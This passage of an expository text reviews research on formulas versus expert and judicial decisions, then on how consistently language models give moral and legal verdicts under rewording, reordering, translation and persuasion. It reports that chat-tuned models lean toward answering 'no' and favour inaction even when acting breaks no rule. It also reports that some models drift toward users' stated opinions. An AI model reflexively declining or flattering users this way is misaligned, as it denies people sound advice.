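Goldberg's explanation was that the formula keeps the expert's policy and drops the scatter. Dawes pointed out that this needs a further test. If the expert's policy is what makes the formula good, it should beat a formula whose weights have nothing to do with the expert. He and Bernard Corrigan therefore put the cues on a common scale, made sure that each counted in the right direction, and chose the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each study. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. These are the average correlations with the true outcomes:

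| What people predicted | Experts or students | Formulas fitted to them | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
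| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the weights taken from the judges, and equal weights did better in every study. The exact weights matter little because different weightings of the same cues tend to rank people similarly. For instance, if X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y still correlates 0.80 with 2X + Y.

This changes what Goldberg's result shows. The fitted formulas did well mainly because they consistently added up sensible cues in the right directions. The weights showed little sign of fine expertise. The experts had contributed the choice of cues and the knowledge of whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, and Dawes thought no formula could replace them in that.

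### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known objection to always following the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. It would be foolish to stick with the prediction, because the formula has no input for broken legs, which are too rare to have shown up in the data.

The case is convincing because the fact is unmistakable and its effect is nearly certain. Most reasons for overriding a formula are weaker. Suppose a formula gets 80 out of 100 yes-or-no cases right. Reversing a right answer makes it wrong, so overrides improve accuracy only when more than half of them reverse one of the formula's 20 mistakes. An expert who overrides ten answers at random will correct about two and make about eight wrong.

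*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured how well bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city did when they overrode an algorithm. The judges saw its recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial, and they often went against it. The paper compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate, so that a judge didn't look worse just for being lenient. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random. On average, the overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

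The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the difference seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. This influence came from outside the case being decided, like those in the disputed research on hunger and football.

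Some people can therefore recognise when an unusual fact justifies overriding the formula, but most who think they can are wrong. The city could not have identified the good judges by their years of experience, which were similar in both groups. Angelova and her colleagues could tell the groups apart only because they had data on outcomes.

Dawes objected to overrides on grounds of fairness as well as accuracy. If a university admits an applicant with a low score because of a special talent, it rejects someone with a higher score who might have shown an equally impressive talent if anyone had looked.

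### Bail and the missing outcomes

The most influential comparison of judges with an algorithm is Jon Kleinberg and colleagues' 2018 study of New York bail decisions. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, explains the main difficulty in such comparisons. Researchers learn whether a defendant misses court or commits a crime only if the judge releases that defendant. They can't assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record, because the judge may have seen something that the record leaves out, such as a gang tattoo.

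Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of this problem because cases were assigned at random to lenient and strict judges. Suppose two judges each get 100 defendants, and the lenient one releases 90 while the strict one releases 80. The researchers can let the algorithm choose ten more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90, then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. Everyone in both groups was released, so the researchers know how they behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers still had to make assumptions, and they tried several.

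"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimated that using an algorithm to decide which defendants to jail before trial could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a risk of 48%, and strict judges drew their extra detainees from across the whole range of risk instead of just jailing the next riskiest people. As in Goldberg's study, a model trained only to predict the judges' decisions did better than the judges.

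The algorithm had an advantage besides consistency. The judges shared a tendency to give the current charge too much weight, so they often released high-risk people accused of something minor and treated low-risk people accused of something serious as dangerous. A model trained to predict the judges' decisions would keep that bias, and only a model trained on outcomes could learn to correct it.

Formulas don't always outperform experts. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that a widely used pretrial score, the Public Safety Assessment, made more mistakes about reoffending than judges working alone and was needlessly harsh in recommending cash bail. The same project included the first randomised field trial of such advice, with 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed it about 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from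 those of judges who didn't see it. Ashesh Rambachan's reanalysis of the New York data found a clear benefit from replacing judges with an algorithm only in cases where they made systematic mistakes. Whether it should replace them in every case depended on how bad one considers jailing people compared with the crimes that jailing prevents.

### Sentencing advice in Virginia

Courts mostly use formulas to advise decision-makers, who may apply consistent recommendations inconsistently. Virginia law now requires this advisory role in the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool*, which leaves sentencing and bail decisions to the judge or another responsible official. *Judging Risk*, in the California Law Review, discusses why decision-makers often fail to use risk tools consistently, even in Virginia, whose instrument others have held up as a national model.

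Yi-Jen Ho, a management scientist at Tulane University, and two co-authors studied more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions. Software scored each offender's risk and recommended alternatives to prison, such as probation, for those with low scores. *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, a January 2024 press release from Tulane, reports that the recommendations made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. They also shortened jail terms by nearly a month on average and narrowed the gap between men's and women's sentences.

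Racial disparity persisted. Judges generally treated Black and White defendants alike on the basis of the risk scores alone. But when the software recommended an alternative to prison, judges rejected its advice disproportionately often for Black defendants. Black defendants were 6% less likely to get an alternative than similar White defendants, and their jail terms averaged a month longer. Jennifer Doleac and Megan Stevenson, who also studied Virginia's sentencing tool, found that judges' departures from its advice disadvantaged Black defendants.

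In these cases the disparity came from the judges' discretion. A court could remove this source of disparity by making the advice binding, but it would also lose any good overrides. The score itself could still be unfair. Risk scores leave out race but usually include past offences, and if police arrest one group more readily, that group's records will look worse.

Ho's claim that following the software's advice reduces reoffending is less secure. About 14% of offenders reoffended when the software and the judge agreed on an alternative to incarceration, compared with nearly 26% when the judge rejected that advice and chose incarceration. Incarceration may have made those people more likely to reoffend, but the judges may also have picked out riskier people whom the score had missed. In a simulation by Stevenson and Doleac, always following the tool's advice led to less imprisonment and slightly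 more reoffending.

A judge can also have a good reason not to follow an accurate prediction. Young offenders reoffend more often than older ones, but many people think youth makes them less to blame. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence for that reason hasn't misjudged the risk. The score predicts only whether the offender will reoffend, while the judge is also deciding what the offender deserves.

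### From predictions to moral verdicts

Each of these comparisons measured predictions against an outcome, even if it was as crude as a missed court date, but no later event will settle whether the officer ought to have waived tenant A's fee. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose risk assessment for their review partly because it has clear outcomes, whereas the legal correctness of an opinion or the right size of a damages award is very hard to measure.

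Goldberg's method seems to address this gap, since he meant it for cases where nobody knows the outcomes. He reasoned that if formulas outperform the experts they model where researchers can check, they probably do so where researchers can't. That inference is reasonable for suicide risk, because there is a fact about what each caller did and the experts' policies are probably better than chance. For moral judgment, the inference requires that there are correct verdicts and that the judge's policy tends towards them.

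The lens model shows why the second condition matters. Suppose the correlation between a judge's policy and the correct verdicts is −0.40, that Rₛ is 0.80, and that the judge has no other skill. The judge's actual verdicts then have a correlation of −0.32 with the correct ones. A formula that follows the policy perfectly has a correlation of −0.40, which is worse because the formula removes the scatter that had weakened the effect of a bad policy. Removing scatter improves accuracy only when the policy is mostly right. A formula applied to moral questions would still be free of scatter and would still treat identical files identically, which is fair. But the evidence that formulas are more accurate doesn't carry over to moral questions, because it came from the outcomes.

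Dawes's results make weights look unimportant, but they relied on two conditions that may not hold in the late-fee cases. People already knew which way each cue pointed, and that direction didn't depend on the other cues. Higher test scores, for example, went with better grades for nearly everyone. In the late-fee cases, the officers disagree about whether a payment record should count at all, and a clumsy letter may count in a tenant's favor if the tenant is still ill, and not count at all otherwise. If a formula counts a cue in the wrong direction, adding the cues more carefully makes its errors more consistent without correcting them.

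Dawes describes one formula that helped settle a dispute about values. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a bullet better at stopping an attacker, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should and shouldn't do, and had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on those points. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each point mattered, so the researchers weighted them equally. The bullet with the highest score was better at stopping people than the one the police were using and less likely to injure them seriously, and the city council accepted it.

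The formula worked well there because the old bullet was worse on both counts, so neither side had to give up its values to prefer the new one. But Dawes notes that for eight of the bullets, no other bullet was better on one count without being worse on the other. Any set of weights would have picked one of those eight, and the choice depended on how heavily a police officer's safety was weighed against a suspect's injuries. The equal weights were a compromise on that question, and nobody had shown that the compromise was correct.

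## Whether a language model keeps its verdict when a case is repeated or reworded

Unlike a formula, a language model can change its verdict from one run to the next, so a test of its invariance has to allow for the changes that happen anyway. Such a test usually goes like this:

1. Researchers give the model the original case several times and record how often the verdict changes on its own.
2. They alter something they consider irrelevant, such as the weather in the story or the order of the answer options.
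3. They count how often the verdict on the altered case differs from the original verdict. This is the flip rate.
4. They compare the flip rate with the scatter from step 1.

If 8% of verdicts change when a case is repeated word for word and 20% change when it is reworded, the rewording adds only about 12 percentage points. The direction of the changes is also informative. Random variation changes "yes" to "no" as often as "no" to "yes", so clearly more changes in one direction suggest that the rewording had an effect.

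### Small changes to everyday dilemmas

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict. A fifth model wrote 11 altered versions of each post. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added a trivial detail, such as unusually warm weather that day. Other versions changed the point of view or added a persuasive remark, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted".

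| Model | Posts on which three identical runs disagreed | Flips after surface edits | Flips after a change of point of view | Flips after persuasive remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

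Surface edits probably changed a few verdicts in every hundred, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that their effect is mostly within the models' own scatter. The scatter figure in the first column is the share of posts on which three runs were not unanimous, while a flip means that one new verdict differed from the majority of those three. If a model gives its usual verdict on a post nine times in ten, three runs will fail to agree 27% of the time, but a fourth run will differ from their majority only about 12% of the time. If only two verdicts are in play on each post, scatter alone would therefore produce a flip rate between a third and two-thirds of the published scatter, or roughly 3% to 6% for the four models together. Some of the edits may also not have been trivial. One removed the sentence giving the narrator's height and weight from a post about body image, and at least three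 of the four models changed their verdicts.

A model's verdict was most likely to flip after an edit on posts where it also varied between identical runs. Verdicts that blamed only the other party were the most stable. Across all the alterations, 58% of flips changed whether the narrator got any blame, and the rest changed only how the model divided the blame.

The study designs are too different to compare the models' scatter of 4% to 13% with the 14% of human ratings that switched sides in a week. The people rated sacrificial dilemmas on a seven-point scale and could remember their earlier answers, while the models chose among five verdicts on everyday quarrels.

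### What the narrator's voice tells a judge

A change in point of view may be relevant to the verdict. People telling a story about themselves choose which facts to include, so a careful judge may discount a self-serving account. Retelling the story as a report about "the main person" removes that reason for caution. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that such rewrites can affect how deliberate an act seems, although two reviewers who checked 100 altered posts found the core conflict intact in all of them.

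The narrator's voice can explain only part of the result, however, because one of the two rewrites kept the story in the first person and still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. The first-person rewrite removed the forum's own language, so "Am I the asshole?" became "Am I at fault?", which is a different question. A man who misses his sister's birthday because he wrote down the wrong date is at fault, but few people would call him an asshole. The researchers also adapted their instructions to the format of each version, which may have caused further flips. The 24.3% figure is good evidence that a model's verdict depends on how people present a dilemma, but it is a poor estimate of how often the model makes a mistake.

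The persuasive remarks are even harder to treat as irrelevant, because some of them add evidence. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is a fact about the narrator's past conduct, like Tenant C's payment record. Others add only an opinion. In one post, a man describes questioning his girlfriend's request for tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one when he ended by asking whether he was in the wrong, but three of the four switched to blaming him when he ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here". The remark may show that he is stubborn, but it doesn't change what he said to her.

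### The same post with different instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed how they asked for the verdict without changing the text of the post. By default, they asked for a verdict and then an explanation. The two alternatives were to reverse that order or to move the instructions into the system message, where developers put general directions for a model. On average, two of these three methods gave the same verdict only 67.6% of the time.

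GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent verdicts of the four models when the researchers repeated a post. But moving the instructions into the system message changed its verdict on 39% of unaltered posts, compared with 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The percentages come from only 100 posts, but the gap is large enough to show that a model's consistency on repeated posts is a poor guide to whether its verdicts will stay the same when the prompt changes.

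The researchers say that the choice of method matters more than any other factor they tested, but this is hard to judge because they sampled equal numbers of posts with each of four verdicts. In the full set, 56% of verdicts blamed the other party, and this was the most stable verdict. A sample with more of the less stable cases will produce more flips whatever the researchers change.

When the models received only the post, with no instruction to judge, the share of verdicts blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. The models mostly offered sympathy and practical advice, and in about a fifth of cases they gave no verdict. Some of this difference could come from the labelling, since two people who sorted a sample of the replies into the five categories agreed on only 66% of them. They agreed on 89% when deciding only whether a reply blamed the narrator.

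Four models that reason at length before answering, including DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, did little better. Their average flip rate on the same sample was 19.4%.

### Later models in conversation

All these models date from 2024 and 2025. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4-pro, along with the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test used 48,000 short simulated conversations about 200 dilemmas. In each conversation, a user described a situation, gave one reason for an act and one against it, and asked what to do. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored all the advice, including its own, from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it").

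Talk about the weather had no effect on the advice. Swapping the order of the two reasons reversed the recommendation in 13% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Giving the reasons in two messages instead of one reversed it in 10% to 24%. The researchers set the temperature to zero but ran each model with a single random seed, so these percentages include any remaining random variation.

Random scatter isn't the whole explanation for the changes, because when the user sent the two reasons in separate messages, all four models gave more weight to the one that came last. When both reasons came in one message, order had no significant effect on the average advice, so more of the changes there could be scatter. A person who raises an objection after hearing some advice may also be hinting that it matters to them, which would make the order a little more relevant than it looks.

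Tennant and colleagues also checked for the opposite fault, missing a difference that matters, by adding facts that ought to change the advice. For example, a user who had been told to expose a resort's unethical practices replied that they had no WiFi and were leaving in two hours. On everyday dilemmas, such facts moved the advice by up to 0.66 points in the expected direction. Claude Opus 4.6 responded least. On dilemmas about risky actions by AI systems, new reasons to act moved its advice by only 0.15 points on average.

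When users stated their own opinion with "I think I should" or "I think I should not", the average advice of the GPT and Gemini models shifted towards the user's view by 0.04 to 0.13 points, far less than a relevant fact could shift it. Stating an opinion had no significant effect on Claude's advice.

### Labels and the word "no"

Relabeling the answer options can change a model's verdict even when the case stays the same. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) used dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups. When they renamed the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 3.1-70B, the most consistent of the four models compared, changed 19.8% of its answers, and the much smaller Llama 2-7B changed 53.2%. These figures include the variation that occurs when the same prompt is repeated.

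A model's preference for a label can look like a moral preference. In an earlier study that Oh and Demberg re-examined, the option that spared more people was labeled "Case 1" about three times as often as "Case 2", so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have appeared to favor saving more people.

Across 16 versions of the prompt, Llama 3.1-70B gave the same answer throughout in 12.6% of cases. The figure is low partly because 16 versions give a model many chances to change its answer. If the changes had been spread randomly across the cases, only about 3% of cases would have kept the same answer throughout, so some cases must have been much more stable than others. The model was most consistent in choosing to save humans over pets. When the groups differed only in gender, its answers to three prompts were not all the same 70% of the time on average, close to the 75% expected from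 coin tosses. Random answers may be appropriate there, because a model that gives no weight to gender has no other basis for its answer if it must choose between killing men and killing women.

A bias towards answering "no" is harder to excuse. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model answers "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping.

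Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found this pattern in most of the models they tested. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). People and models answered the same reworded dilemmas, so the comparison is fair. The 474 participants in the second study showed no general lean towards "no", and wording affected their answers much less than the models'. A third study, with 491 participants and dilemmas adapted from Reddit, found the same difference.

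The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Such a preference can be consistent, since many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it, and a judge could apply that view in every case. This defence is less convincing here because Dolan reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule.

Cheung and colleagues traced both tendencies to the training that turns a model into a chatbot. The chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had them, but the version without that training did not, nor did a version trained on data from psychology experiments. The comparison covers only one family of models.

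### Separating the answer from the view behind it

In a yes-or-no question, a model that answers "no" is giving a verdict, but it is also choosing a particular word and a particular place in the list of options. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, argues that turning the question round can't show which of these caused a flip. His design varies the question ("Do you approve?" or "Do you oppose?") and the order of the options separately. Suppose a model supports an act at these rates:

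| Option printed first | Supports the act when asked "Do you approve?" | Supports the act when asked "Do you oppose?" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 30% | 90% | −0.6 |
| "No" | 50% | 70% | −0.2 |

Supporting the act means answering "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, so a negative difference means a pull towards "no". The effect of the word stays the same when the order changes, while the effect of position reverses:

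- effect of the word = (−0.6 + −0.2) / 2 = −0.4
- effect of position = (−0.6 − −0.2) / 2 = −0.2

The model is biased towards the word "no" and towards whichever option comes last. Averaging its four answers cancels out these two effects and gives 60% in favour, which is the best estimate of its verdict.

Further questions replace "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B and swap the labels' meanings. This shows whether a model still tends to affirm or reject whatever the question proposes. A model could also answer "no" twice without contradicting itself if it neither approves nor opposes. The neutral labels test this explanation, because such a model should reject both proposals under them too.

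Huang gave ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models about 1.35 million questions on 20 dilemmas, with various amounts of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning leaned most towards "no", at −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. Of this, −0.70 came from the word "no" itself and −0.21 from its position. With neutral labels, the model had almost no tendency to affirm or reject. The strongest "no" effects therefore came mostly from the form of the answer.

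Some newer models had the opposite problem. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed almost no lean in the yes-or-no questions, but with neutral labels it had a pull of +0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. In yes-or-no questions, a pull towards the word "no" can offset a pull towards affirming and hide it. More reasoning cut Luna's pull to +0.22 and greatly reduced Sonnet 4.5's lean towards "no", but some effects remained in some models.

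Huang also had each model rate the two possible acts on numerical scales, using 24 different forms of the question. From these ratings he estimated its view of each dilemma, θ, which runs from −1 to 1. He then modelled the probability of supporting an act as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m) / s))

where m is the push from the form of the question and s is how gradually the model's answers change as its view changes. Take m = 0.2 and s = 0.1. On a dilemma where θ is zero, the two forms of the question give probabilities of 88% and 12%. Where θ is 0.8, both give more than 99%. The same push can reverse a close call and have no visible effect on a clear one.

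A model can pass a test of rewording because it finds the cases easy. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis, yet its verdicts hardly changed with the answer word, so easy cases don't explain its stability on that point. The answer word also had little overall effect on Gemini 3 Flash, but only three of the dilemmas were close calls for that model.

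The models' underlying views seem steadier than their one-word answers. When Huang let them state a decision in their own words and had other models classify the replies, the results correlated at 0.87 with the numerical ratings in the typical configuration. The different forms of the rating question also gave similar results. This suggests that many flips come from the answer format rather than from a change of moral view. However, the dilemmas were well known and may have appeared in the models' training data, and the stories themselves never changed. Whatever its cause, a flip is just as much of a problem for someone who asks one yes-or-no question and acts on the reply.

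### One dilemma in six languages

Translating a case changes every word but is meant to preserve the facts. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They scored the verdicts against human answers using weighted F1, where 1 is a perfect match. On cases that came with English answers, the models matched those answers best in English, but on a Chinese set they did slightly better in Russian and English than in Chinese.

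A fourth collection had separate answers from speakers of each language. The models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. These scores measure agreement with people, not whether verdicts stay the same across languages, so a model could score the same in two languages while giving different verdicts on many cases. On the translated sets, though, the human answers stayed the same, so a difference in scores means at least some verdicts changed with the language.

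Language can be relevant if it tells the model which community's norms apply. A favour that seems generous in one country might be an ordinary duty in another. But Farid and colleagues found only sparse and inconsistent links between each community's values and the models' decisions. In the model whose explanations they examined, reasoning about overall consequences was the most common kind in every language except Hindi. The differences between languages therefore look more like uneven ability than respect for local norms. A housing office could translate every tenant's letter into English before a model reads it, but the verdict would then depend partly on the translator's wording.

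## Models and human judges given the same case files

A language model that changes some of its verdicts could still be more consistent than the people it would replace. Giving both the same cases tests this. In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Saran, an independent researcher, gave GPT-4o a case file that US federal judges had already ruled on in an experiment. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), they gave GPT-5 a different file.

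### A war crimes appeal

The first file comes from an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in which 31 federal judges each had an hour to decide an appeal based on a real case from the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal. A senior commander had supported an army that attacked civilians, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards those crimes.

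Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant independently, which made four versions of the file (a 2 × 2 factorial design). The judges read a precedent, an earlier ruling by the tribunal, that supported either upholding the conviction or reversing it. The defendant either regretted the war's violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. Because each precedent appeared with each defendant, the researchers could measure the effects of law and sympathy separately.

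Spamann and Klöhn later gave the file to 91 law students, and Posner and Saran gave each version to GPT-4o 25 times. The results in *Judge AI* imply that these shares voted to uphold the conviction:

| Defendant | Precedent supports | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remorseful | Upholding | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Remorseful | Reversing | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unrepentant | Upholding | 100% | 92% | 96% |
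| Unrepentant | Reversing | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Overall, the judges upheld 56% of the remorseful man's convictions and 93% of the unrepentant man's. GPT-4o upheld 90% and 84% respectively, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. It did respond to precedent, upholding 98% of convictions when the precedent supported them and 76% when it didn't. The judges went against precedent, upholding 65% of convictions when it supported them and 86% when it didn't.

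Nearly all of the judges' response to sympathy comes from the first row, where the percentages are consistent with only ten judges, six of whom reversed the conviction. When the precedent supported reversal, the judges treated the two defendants almost alike. Posner and Saran also acknowledge that the precedents weren't binding, and that a judge might take a defendant's remorse as a sign of what he had intended.

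Sympathy did not affect GPT-4o's verdicts, but they were inconsistent in other ways. Posner and Saran later repeated all 100 requests with the same seeds, which are supposed to fix a model's random choices, and 24 verdicts changed. About 20 would have changed with fresh random draws at the rates in the table. When they asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge, sympathy did affect its answers, but by their account the model endorsed the remorseful man's conviction more often.

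Posner and Saran ran 14 further tests with various models and temperature settings. In 12 of these, the model's verdicts were closer to the students' than to the judges'. But sympathy had a significant effect in half of the tests of models that could read the whole file, and in one of them sympathy again worked against the remorseful man. GPT-4o had relied on summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent because the full texts were too long for it. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries removed the subtle details that would have aroused sympathy. This is hard to reconcile with their account of the materials, in which those details appeared only in the statement of facts and the lawyers' briefs, both of which GPT-4o received word for word.

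### A car crash and a cap on damages

The second file is a more ordinary case. Klerman and Spamann (2024) asked 61 federal judges which state's law should govern the damages for a passenger badly injured in a car crash. A court had valued her pain and suffering at $750,000. Nebraska law would let her collect all of it, while Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000.

The answer depended on where the court sat. A Wyoming court has to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both parties lived at the time. They varied the court, the location of the accident and which party deserved sympathy (one version of the driver was a paramedic, another a drug dealer), giving a 2 × 2 × 2 design with eight versions. Sympathy had no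 significant effect, so the table combines versions that differ only in which party deserved it.

| Court | Accident | Both parties' home | Correct law | Judges who applied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska, no cap | 7 of 8 |
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas, cap | 3 of 5 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas, cap | 6 of 23 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska, no cap | 16 of 25 |

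The judges applied the correct law 32 times out of 61, or 52%. Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 each of the eight versions 25 times, and it was right all 200 times. It couldn't name the study the file came from, so it probably wasn't reciting known answers.

A score of 52% could come from a firm policy as well as from guessing, since a judge who always refused to apply the cap would be right in half of the versions. In fact, 69% of the judges chose Nebraska law, though it was correct in only 54% of their cases. Posner and Saran suspect that many of them thought it unjust to limit a badly injured woman's compensation.

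GPT-4.1 was consistent but scored only 50%. It followed the law every time in South Dakota and never in Wyoming, apparently because it always applied the law of the parties' home state. Llama 4 Scout also scored 50%, Llama 4 Maverick 75%, o4-mini 79%, GPT-4o 90% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's 100%.

GPT-4.1's results also illustrate a flaw in the design that both pairs of researchers acknowledge. Wyoming's test is a rule and South Dakota's is a standard, but the two tests also favour different states. If judges follow the law more often in Wyoming, they may find rules harder to evade, or they may think the place of the accident ought to matter. Similarly, GPT-4.1 appears to follow standards more than rules, but it may only be favouring the home state whichever test applies.

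Posner and Saran don't think every departure in South Dakota was a mistake, because the standard lets a court weigh other connections to a state. The 13 Wyoming judges are therefore the clearest comparison. Ten of them, or 77%, followed the law, which is significantly below GPT-5's perfect score but much better than 52%.

### Measuring models against the judges' average

Sentencing has no answer key like Wyoming's. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared 123 retired judges with GPT, Gemini and Claude models on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. The researchers accepted that nobody knows the correct sentence, and measured accuracy against the judges' average instead. All the models deviated less from that average than the judges did, and the researchers concluded that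 models can sentence more accurately if people prompt them properly.

A judge with little scatter is unlikely to fail this test. In the earlier example, judges give either three years or seven, each two years away from their average of five. A machine that always gives three and a half years does better than they do, as does one that always gives six and a half, because each is only a year and a half from that average. A machine that always gave 20 years would fail, but the test can't show which of the first two is nearer the right sentence.

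The researchers argue that a model that passes this minimal test must be closer to any plausible correct sentence. That would be true if the model's average matched the judges' average, because the two would then have the same bias and the model would have less noise. Otherwise it can fail. Suppose the right sentence is three years and the machine always gives six and a half:

- machine's mean squared error = (6.5 − 3)² = 12.25
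- judges' mean squared error = (5 − 3)² + 2² = 8

The machine passes the consistency test but makes larger errors than the judges. Its errors would be smaller than theirs only if the right sentence were longer than about four years and five months.

The comparison of scatter also mixes two kinds of consistency. The judges' scatter is disagreement among 123 people, while the variation in one model's answers is closer to a single judge's inconsistency from day to day. One retired judge who sentenced the same offender 100 times might also give very similar sentences.

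### Unstable answers and persuasive advocates

GPT-5's perfect score came from a case where the legal tests, at least as the researchers read them, pointed to one answer. Models do worse on closer questions. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win in disputes that had divided US appeals judges. According to Posner and Saran, some models answered up to half the questions inconsistently, even at temperature zero.

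*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 split decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models, acting as advocates, wrote arguments for each side. A judge model then received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party, written by different advocates. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so each should have won about half the time if argument quality made no difference. Across 20 judge set-ups, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of cases on average. The best advocate won between 63% and more than 90% of cases against the worst.

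A court wants some of this, since hearing arguments would be pointless if they couldn't change the result. But a party with a weak advocate is in much the same position as Tenant B with the clumsy letter. To test whether substance or presentation was responsible, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the lawyers' arguments from the real case. If the weaker advocates had been losing because they missed good points, the summary should have helped them. The advocates' identity mattered less for 14 of the 20 judge set-ups, but the change was small and never statistically significant, so presentation may still explain much of the effect.

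A model that advocates can't sway may not be judging cases independently. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was the least persuadable judge, yet reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed its verdict in 58% of trials. Suttle and Lillis suspect that it was partly guessing.

Reversing the order of the arguments changed the verdict in at least 11% of trials for every judge. The paper concludes that this goes well beyond the models' ordinary instability in almost all cases, but the evidence is weaker for the steadiest models. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual verdict 92% of the time. Two such runs would disagree 8% to 15% of the time, depending on whether the unusual verdicts were concentrated in a few cases, so ordinary instability could explain the 11% that changed when the order was reversed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual verdict 97% of the time, so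 repetition alone would change about 3% to 6% of its verdicts. Reversing the order changed 18%, which suggests an effect. However, the arguments might also make a model less steady, and a test without them can't measure that.

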